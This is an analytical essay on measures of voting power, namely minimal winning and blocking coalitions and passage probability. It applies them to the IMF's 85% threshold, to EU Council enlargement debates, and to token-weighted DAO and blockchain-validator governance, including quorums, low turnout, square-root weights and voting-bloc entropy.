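The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes. At that threshold, the smallest winning coalition (L) has 47 of the 191 members, and the smallest blocking coalition (B) has one, because the United States can block alone.

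In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled members' financial contributions and gave emerging economies a larger share. Part of the reform was an amendment to the IMF's founding agreement, which needed acceptance by three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. The rest could not take effect until the amendment did. By late 2013 more than 130 members, with over three quarters of the votes, had accepted the amendment, but the United States had not. Its government supported the reform but needed approval from Congress, which came only in December 2015. The reform took effect the following month, five years after the governors' vote.

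L would not have helped predict this delay. The reform had far more supporters than the minimum, and no number of additional small countries could have replaced the one that was missing. B identified the obstacle but not its source within that country, because B treats each member as a single actor and this member's legislature had blocking coalitions of its own.

Later reviews of the contributions faced the same veto. The fifteenth closed in early 2020 without an increase because the United States opposed one. In the sixteenth, the governors agreed in December 2023 to raise all contributions by half and leave the shares unchanged. This increase also needs the consent of members with 85% of the total. The original deadline passed in November 2024, and the increase had still not taken effect in autumn 2025.

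But a B of one does not mean that deadlock is likely. In 2020 many countries wanted the IMF to create new reserve assets and distribute them among its members, which also takes 85% of the votes. The American government objected, and the IMF did not do it. A new administration supported the idea, and in August 2021 the governors approved $650 billion, the largest distribution in the IMF's history. L, B and A were practically the same in both years, but one member's preference had changed. Computing B identifies the member whose preference matters, while A, at less than 0.01%, would suggest that such decisions hardly ever pass.

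### Preferences and coin tosses

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis had made this kind of objection in the 1990s. They argued that power indices treat all coalitions as equally likely and leave out what members want and who controls the agenda. Hosli and Machover quote their remark that Europe's divisions "do not resemble the motion of gas molecules in a container". Governments with similar views tend to vote together, and the Commission decides what they vote on.

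A simple model illustrates how much this could matter for the Council. Suppose each government has a preferred position on a line from the weakest to the strictest product standard, and supports any change that brings the law closer to it. If, for simplicity, all members have equal weight, the quota before 2004 would then have required eleven of the fifteen. Eleven members want a stricter law only if the current one is weaker than the fifth-lowest preferred position, and eleven want a weaker law only if it is stricter than the eleventh-lowest. A law between those two positions cannot be changed. If the fifteen positions are evenly spaced, this range covers 6/16, or 38%, of the line.

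The Nice quota required twenty of 27 members, so a law between the eighth and the twentieth members' positions could not be changed. If the newcomers' views were spread out like those of the old members, this interval covered 12/28, or 43%, of the line. That is only a seventh longer than before the twelve joined, while A fell by about three quarters. If all twelve had wanted the weakest possible standard, the interval would have covered half the line. Kaveshnikov and Domanov think the newcomers' preferences were mostly within the range of the old members', and this is one of their two explanations for why decisions did not slow down.

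The coin-toss assumption has also failed a direct test. In 2004 the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientists Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared it with American and European election results. If voters toss coins, the chance that one vote decides an election is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In the real elections, the chance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, because large electorates produce wide margins far more often than coin tosses would. The data cover citizens rather than governments, but votes in any body whose members respond to the same events should also be more lopsided than coin tosses.

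The average of h, the version of A in which members share the same probability of voting yes, allows for this. With equal weights, it falls only from 5/16 to 8/28, or from 0.31 to 0.29. The change is also small in the model with positions on a line, because the stuck share there is exactly one minus twice this average. A forecaster using this average instead of A would have expected enlargement to make only a slight difference, which is much closer to what happened.

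### The reply that the measures judge only the rule

The economist Max Albert raised a more basic objection, that the theory of power indices contains no testable claims about how people behave and therefore does not belong to political science.

Hosli and Machover accept that real governments do not vote by tossing coins, but reply that the measures describe the power a rule gives its members before anyone knows what they will want. Austria and Sweden each had four votes in the fifteen-member Council. Their actual influence surely differed, but the rule gave them equal power, as its designers intended. One can see this only by ignoring the two countries' interests. Hosli and Machover compare this equal power to equality before the law, which does not guarantee equal success.

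A good defence of using A to compare rules is that it gives the same ranking as the method of Tsebelis, who criticised it. His method starts from the actors whose agreement a change requires. Yataganas and Tsebelis (2005) used it in *The Treaty of Nice, the Convention Draft and the Constitution for Europe* and found that decisions would be hardest under the Nice rules and easiest under an earlier draft of the constitution, with the version signed in 2004 midway between them.

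But Hosli and Machover also claim that treating all coalitions as equally likely gives the best available estimate of members' long-run power, since nobody can foresee which issues will come up. This is a claim about behaviour, and their warning of near paralysis needed something like it, because a description of a rule alone makes no forecast that later events could prove wrong.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a vote

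Moberg objects, from experience, that the forecasters treated the Council as a game of bingo, in which members vote once, independently, and either get a decision or do not. In reality officials negotiate for months. If some governments can block a proposal, the others offer them concessions until enough of them agree. Once it is clear that the opponents cannot block it, they quickly settle for the best terms they can get. In his view, the weights and thresholds rarely determine whether the Council reaches a decision, but they affect its content.

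Voting power therefore matters even when no vote is held. In *The Voting System in the Council of the European Union* (1998), Moberg writes that negotiators always keep voting power in mind, including when they choose allies. They track something close to B, but they also identify the states involved. After Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, for example, negotiators knew that blocking took at least two large states and a medium-sized one.

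Hosli and Machover agree with Moberg's description but draw the opposite conclusion. They say that each time the Commission sounds out governments and drops a draft that lacks support, the Council has in effect voted it down. The Council votes formally only when a proposal is certain to pass, so a record of nearly unanimous approvals is little evidence of how hard it was to reach agreement. They compare Moberg's confidence to that of a camel driver who keeps adding straw because the camel has always managed so far.

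They are right that consensus can hide a struggle, since a government that expects to lose may vote yes to avoid embarrassment at home. Counting negative votes therefore understates disagreement. But if the odds against each informal attempt had become four times as long, negotiators should have needed more attempts, and laws should have taken longer to pass or become fewer. On the whole, neither happened. Governments may have kept up the pace by agreeing on weaker laws, a possibility Hosli and Machover had allowed for. Toshkov notes that nobody has found a way to measure the importance of each act, so his counts cannot rule this out.

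### Counting the ways to block

Governments negotiating over the voting rules compared their shares of a blocking minority, meaning a state's votes divided by the number needed to block. Hosli and Machover show that this comparison can mislead, using the rule [5; 4, 2, 1], where three votes are enough to block. The member with two votes has twice the share of the member with one, but they have equal blocking power because each needs either the other or the heaviest member to block.

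In *Elephant in the Room*, Kleinowski (2024) instead counts the minimal blocking coalitions of each size under the Council's present rule. He first removes coalitions he considers unrealistic. The Commission consults governments before it proposes anything, so he assumes at least fifteen of the 27 states support each proposal and at most two of the five largest oppose it. These assumptions cut the number of minimal blocking coalitions from 3.6 million to 245,000. The table shows the smallest ones.

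| States in the coalition | Minimal blocking coalitions | With Germany | Without Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 331 | 324 | 7 |
| 5 | 459 | 303 | 156 |
| 6 | 2,402 | 1,219 | 1,183 |
| 7 | 7,011 | 2,399 | 4,612 |
| 8 | 16,864 | 4,617 | 12,247 |

The smallest blocking coalition has four states (B = 4) whether or not Germany supports a proposal, but Germany belongs to 98% of the blocking coalitions of that size. If Germany is in favour, only seven coalitions of four states can block the proposal, and all seven include France and Italy. Kleinowski considers blocking coalitions of up to eight states because nine or more very rarely try to block together. These counts are more useful than B alone to a government looking for allies.

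Some of the figures depend more on his assumptions than on the rule. Poland has about twice Romania's population, but it belongs to only one of the 331 four-state blocking coalitions, while Romania belongs to 57. This is because he excluded every coalition in which Poland joins two other large states.

His evidence for that exclusion is that the Council adopted no law by qualified majority against three large states between July 2009 and February 2022. But three large states can easily find enough partners to block a law, so the absence of such laws shows that their objections succeed, not that they are rare. The other assumption has better support. Of 105 proposals that stalled or that the Commission withdrew, only seven lacked the backing of most governments, four because of Gibraltar's status and three because of disputes over the legal basis.

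Under the same assumptions, 17.7 million of the 32.8 million possible coalitions of supporters win, so A rises from 13.2% to 54% even though the voting rule is unchanged. Much of the increase follows directly from requiring fifteen states in favour, which meets one of the rule's two conditions in advance. L is still fifteen and B is still four.

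## Token-weighted organisations: the same number read as a measure of concentration

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, makes decisions, such as how to spend a common treasury, by votes recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its members hold tokens, each worth one vote. In many DAOs, holders must first assign their votes to a delegate, who can be the holder or someone else, and the delegate casts all the votes assigned to them. Because the ledger is public, researchers can look up the voters' weights and compute L, the size of the smallest winning coalition, for dozens of DAOs.

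The Nakamoto coefficient of a DAO is the smallest number of addresses that together hold more than 50% of the voting power. This is L for a quota of just over half the votes. The coefficient is named after the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. Balaji Srinivasan first described it formally in 2017, according to *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023).

Aziz took a small L as a sign that a body can easily change the status quo, but blockchain researchers see it as a warning that a few people could take control of a DAO and, for example, pay themselves from the treasury. Both readings are correct, since two delegates who can pass a useful proposal on their own can also pass a harmful one.

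With a quota of just over half, L also equals B, the size of the smallest blocking coalition, unless some group holds exactly half the votes. A coefficient of two therefore means that two delegates together can pass or block anything. The coefficient is almost useless for detecting deadlock, because if everybody votes, A is about one half whether the coefficient is one or a hundred. A DAO that cannot decide must have some other problem, and the most obvious candidate is low turnout.

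### Validators and the one-third threshold

Blockchains also use weighted votes to agree on the ledger itself. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2023) covers systems in which computers called validators vote on each new block of transactions. Each validator's weight is proportional to the tokens it has deposited, and a block needs two thirds of the total weight to pass.

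Motepalli and Jacobsen define two coefficients for this vote. The "safety" coefficient is the smallest number of validators with two thirds of the weight, which is L. The "liveness" coefficient is the smallest number with one third, which is B except when a group has exactly one third, since the others then still have the two thirds they need to continue. If a blocking coalition stops voting, the chain adds no new blocks, so deadlock is more serious here than in a legislature, where the old laws still apply.

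They want both coefficients to be high. Someone who wants an effective legislature also wants a high B, so that blocking takes many members, but prefers a low L.

The safety coefficient can overstate safety if validators cheat. L counts voters on the assumption that each votes only once. Any two coalitions that each hold two thirds of the weight must share members with at least a third of it. If the honest validators are split between two conflicting blocks, dishonest validators with a third of the weight could vote for both blocks and complete a winning coalition for each.

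### Measurements from 2022 to 2026

Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, studied three prominent DAOs: Compound, which runs a lending service; Uniswap, which runs an exchange for crypto tokens; and ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses. Feichtinger and colleagues then covered 21 DAOs, excluding tokens held by exchanges and automated programs because the tokens' owners generally could not vote with them.

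Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues describe the current situation in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, published in November 2026. They started with all 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a platform for DAO votes, and kept the 54 that passed their checks, including one for a reliable match between the DAO's token and market data. They had figures for individual delegates in 52 of these.

| Data from | Sample | Delegates needed for a majority (L) |
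|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Compound, Uniswap and ENS | 8, 11 and 18 |
| 31 January 2023 | 21 DAOs | Median 3, range 1 to 19; fewer than ten in 17 of them |
| 5 October 2026 | 52 DAOs | Median 2, mean 3.1, range 1 to 15 |

The samples differ too much for the table to show a trend, but control is concentrated in all three. In the median DAO of 2026, the largest delegate had 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest had 98%. Madhwal and colleagues also report the sum of the squared vote shares, which has a median of 0.25. Its reciprocal, 4, is the effective number of members used earlier in the bound on A, so the typical DAO behaves roughly like a body of four equal members. DAOs with more valuable tokens tend to have more delegates, but the study found no clear link between a token's value and L.

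The result depends on whether one counts holders or delegates. In 2023 a majority in ENS took the 94 largest holders but only 19 delegates, and a majority in Compound took 25 holders but only six delegates. Delegation usually lowers L because it combines many holdings into one vote. In Fei, another of the 21, a majority took seven holders but twelve delegates, which can happen when some of the largest holders don't delegate their tokens.

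### Reaching a quorum and winning the vote

Many DAOs also have a quorum, a minimum number of votes that a ballot must attract for its result to count. Madhwal and colleagues calculated the smallest number of delegates who could meet the quorum together without anyone else's votes. In the 38 DAOs for which they could calculate it, the median was one delegate, the mean 2.7 and the maximum 18. The largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in 24 of the 38.

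The largest delegate can still be outvoted. A delegate with 42% of the votes can meet the quorum alone, but loses if delegates with more votes between them vote no. When the quorum is less than half the votes, the number of delegates a proposal needs therefore ranges from just enough to meet the quorum, if nobody opposes it, to L, if everybody else does.

In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total number of votes delegated at the time, so even a unanimous vote would have failed. There are no winning coalitions in such a DAO, so A is zero and L, strictly speaking, doesn't exist. The Nakamoto coefficient still has a value, because researchers calculate it from half the delegated votes and ignore the quorum. A high value would look like healthy decentralisation even though the DAO can't pass any proposal.

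Holders could end this kind of deadlock by delegating more tokens, but most of these DAOs may have nobody left who wants to. Only 25 of the 54 DAOs had completed a vote in the previous year, and in 23 of those the delegates could reach the quorum. At least nine of the 11 blocked DAOs had therefore gone a year without completing a vote. The data do not show whether these DAOs stopped voting because they could not reach a quorum or lost their quorum because people had already left.

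A quorum can also reward opponents for not voting. Suppose the quorum is 30% of all votes, and holders with 25% favour a proposal while holders with 10% oppose it. If both groups vote, turnout is 35% and the proposal passes, but if the opponents don't vote, turnout is 25% and it fails. A quorum that counts only votes in favour removes this incentive.

### When holders do not vote

In the median DAO studied by Madhwal and colleagues, voters used 4.3% of all tokens on recent proposals. Fritsch and colleagues found that voters used less than 10% of Compound's and Uniswap's tokens in an average vote, or about 15% of the tokens in circulation. At that turnout, 7.5% of the circulating tokens would have been enough to win. They compare this turnout with about 70% among shareholders of American companies.

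If the threshold is a majority of the votes *cast*, low turnout gives the largest holders more control. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a DAO in which holders of half the tokens abstain and the small holders who vote favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat it. The small holders who vote have 37.4%, split into 24.9% for and 12.5% against, and the large holders raise the vote against to 25.1%.

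If a proposal needs a majority of *all* votes, every abstention counts against it, as in the Council of 1958. Low turnout then makes deadlock more likely. An invented DAO shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Its five delegates have 41%, 17%, 15%, 14% and 13% of the votes, so its Nakamoto coefficient is two. All five favour a proposal, but each votes only with a certain probability, independently of the others.

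| Each delegate's chance of voting | Passes with a majority of votes cast and a 25% quorum | Passes with a majority of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 12% |
| 50% | 84% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 88% |

The last column is the passage curve h(p), with turnout in place of support. Because nobody votes against, the middle column is the passage curve of a rule whose quota equals the quorum. Both rules have the same Nakamoto coefficient and unanimous support, but very different risks of failure.

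L is also based on the heaviest members, who may not vote. If the delegate with 41% never votes and each of the others votes 80% of the time, the chance of passing falls only from 99% to 97% under the first rule. Under the second it falls from 88% to 41%, because all four remaining delegates must now vote. In March 2022, for example, Uniswap's second-largest delegate held almost 12.8 million tokens, about 6% of the delegated votes, and had never voted.

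Most large delegates vote, and Fritsch and colleagues examined how often they determine the result. They call a delegate's power "potential" when the delegate could have changed the result by voting the other way, and "exercised" when the result would have been different without the delegate's votes. Both measures are similar to counting how often a member is critical, but they use actual ballots instead of all possible coalitions. One Compound delegate could have changed the result in five of the nine votes they took part in.

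Large delegates exercised much less power than they had, because they usually agreed with small delegates. The largest delegates, who together held at least 90% of the votes, took a different side from the rest on only six of Compound's 84 proposals. They could have taken control, as the small L indicated, but they seldom overruled the others.

### Power and stake

In *Swimming with Whales*, whose title refers to very large holders, Zhang, Schneider and colleagues (2026) apply the absolute Banzhaf index to token-weighted votes. They prove that no method of converting holdings into weights and applying a quota can always make power proportional to holdings. A holder's index is the number of cases in which its vote is decisive, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of holders. With five holders, the smallest nonzero index is therefore 1/16, so a holder with a thousandth of the largest holder's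 tokens must have either no power or far more than its proportional share.

Zhang and colleagues also studied Project Catalyst, in which holders of the Cardano blockchain's cryptocurrency vote on which projects to fund. Catalyst ranks projects by the votes in their favour and funds them from the top until the money runs out. In its thirteenth round, the last projects to be funded had the support of about 7% of the tokens, and they treat this share as the effective quota.

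They simulated bodies of 30 to 80 holders with token holdings as unequal as Catalyst's. On average, power per token was most even with a quota near one half, and a quota of 7% made the imbalance worse. Their own research was funded in that round, and 92% of its votes came from one holder. But another project won funding with over 500 million votes and no support from the largest holder, who had about 180 million.

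Catalyst's projects compete for a fixed budget, so a low quota doesn't carry the usual danger that two opposing sides can both win. Deadlock is also a minor concern, because money can be spent without holders agreeing on a single outcome. The concentration of votes mainly affects who receives the money.

### Square-root weights for tokens

One proposed remedy is to make voting weight proportional to the square root of a holder's tokens. Penrose suggested square roots for countries to give their citizens equal influence, while DAO designers want to limit the largest holders.

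Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, prove that giving each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens reduces the largest holders' share of the votes. If everyone's tokens are divided by the holding of the kth-largest holder, the k largest holders have at least 1 each and the others at most 1. Taking square roots then never raises the figures of the k largest or lowers those of the others, so the share of the k largest cannot rise. If they could not reach the threshold before, they still can't, so L, the size of the smallest winning coalition, never falls. The same argument works for any power between zero and one.

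Square-root weights do not always raise L, although Kovalchuk and colleagues state that it strictly rises. With holdings of 4 and 1, the weights become 2 and 1, and the larger holder still has a majority alone. In practice the increase is often large. Motepalli and Jacobsen calculate that square-root weights would raise the liveness coefficient by 101% and the safety coefficient by 80%, on average across ten blockchains.

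But a holder can get around the square root by splitting tokens among several accounts. Zhang and colleagues give an example with five holders, who have 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600 tokens and decide by majority. The table adds L to their figures, and its last row extends the example to three accounts.

| Voting weights | Largest holder's accounts | L, counting accounts | L, counting owners | Largest holder's Banzhaf index |
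|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One of 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square roots | One of 600 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Square roots | Two of 300 | 3 | 2 | 0.875 |
| Square roots | Three of 200 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With three accounts, the largest holder has a weight of 3 × √200 = 42.4 against 36.8 for everyone else, and is a dictator again. Yet the Nakamoto coefficient, which researchers calculate from accounts, is three, higher than when the rule restrained this holder. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that account-splitting does not work if holders can use their full square-root weight on every proposal, but it works in this example, where they can. The remedy needs some way of checking who owns each account.

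Holders can also evade the square root by cooperating, if the rule lets them divide their tokens among proposals and takes the square root of each part. Suppose three holders have three tokens each and each favours a different proposal. If each holder puts all three tokens on their favourite, each proposal gets √3, or about 1.7, votes. If they agree to put one token each on every proposal, each proposal gets three votes.

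### Accounts, owners and blocs

Fábrega and colleagues object to any measure based on accounts. One person can own many accounts, and separate owners may vote alike because they share interests, follow an influential member or have taken a bribe. The researchers propose grouping holders who gain and lose similarly from the outcomes, then measuring how evenly the tokens are spread over these groups. They call this measure voting-bloc entropy.

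In its simplest version, this measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the largest bloc's share of the tokens. The figure is 2 if the largest bloc has a quarter of the tokens, 1 if it has half and 0 if it has all of them. Splitting an account does not change the figure, because the new accounts have the same interests and so stay in the same bloc.

The two approaches can disagree about delegation. By the usual count, delegation reduced the number of voters needed for a majority in ENS from 94 to 19. Fábrega and colleagues treat holders who take no interest in votes as one large bloc, the "inactivity whale". Delegation to several people with different views breaks up this bloc, so it can make a DAO less centralised by their measure. It also makes a quorum easier to reach if the delegates vote more often than the holders did.

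Nobody can observe holders' interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate the blocs from voting records. As a test, they compared Uniswap's preliminary votes, which help members reach agreement on a proposal, with its final votes. As they had expected, entropy was lower in the final votes (0.66) than in the preliminary ones (0.78). Account balances alone would show no such difference. But the test also shows that the measure counts agreement reached through discussion as centralisation, just like control by one owner. An owner could also disguise a bloc by making some accounts vote differently on proposals that don't matter.

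They report average entropies and Nakamoto coefficients for several DAOs. Uniswap has an entropy of 0.74 and a coefficient of 28, and Nouns DAO has 0.88 and 35. An entropy of 0.74 corresponds to a largest bloc with about 60% of the tokens, and 0.88 to one with about 54%. If each bloc counted as one member, L would be one in both cases.

These figures partly reflect the method, which always sorted voters into three blocs, a number chosen to match votes for, votes against and abstentions. With three blocs, the largest must have at least a third of the tokens, however varied the holders' views are. The largest bloc may also consist mainly of people who seldom vote, which would make it more likely to leave a DAO short of its quorum than to take control of it.
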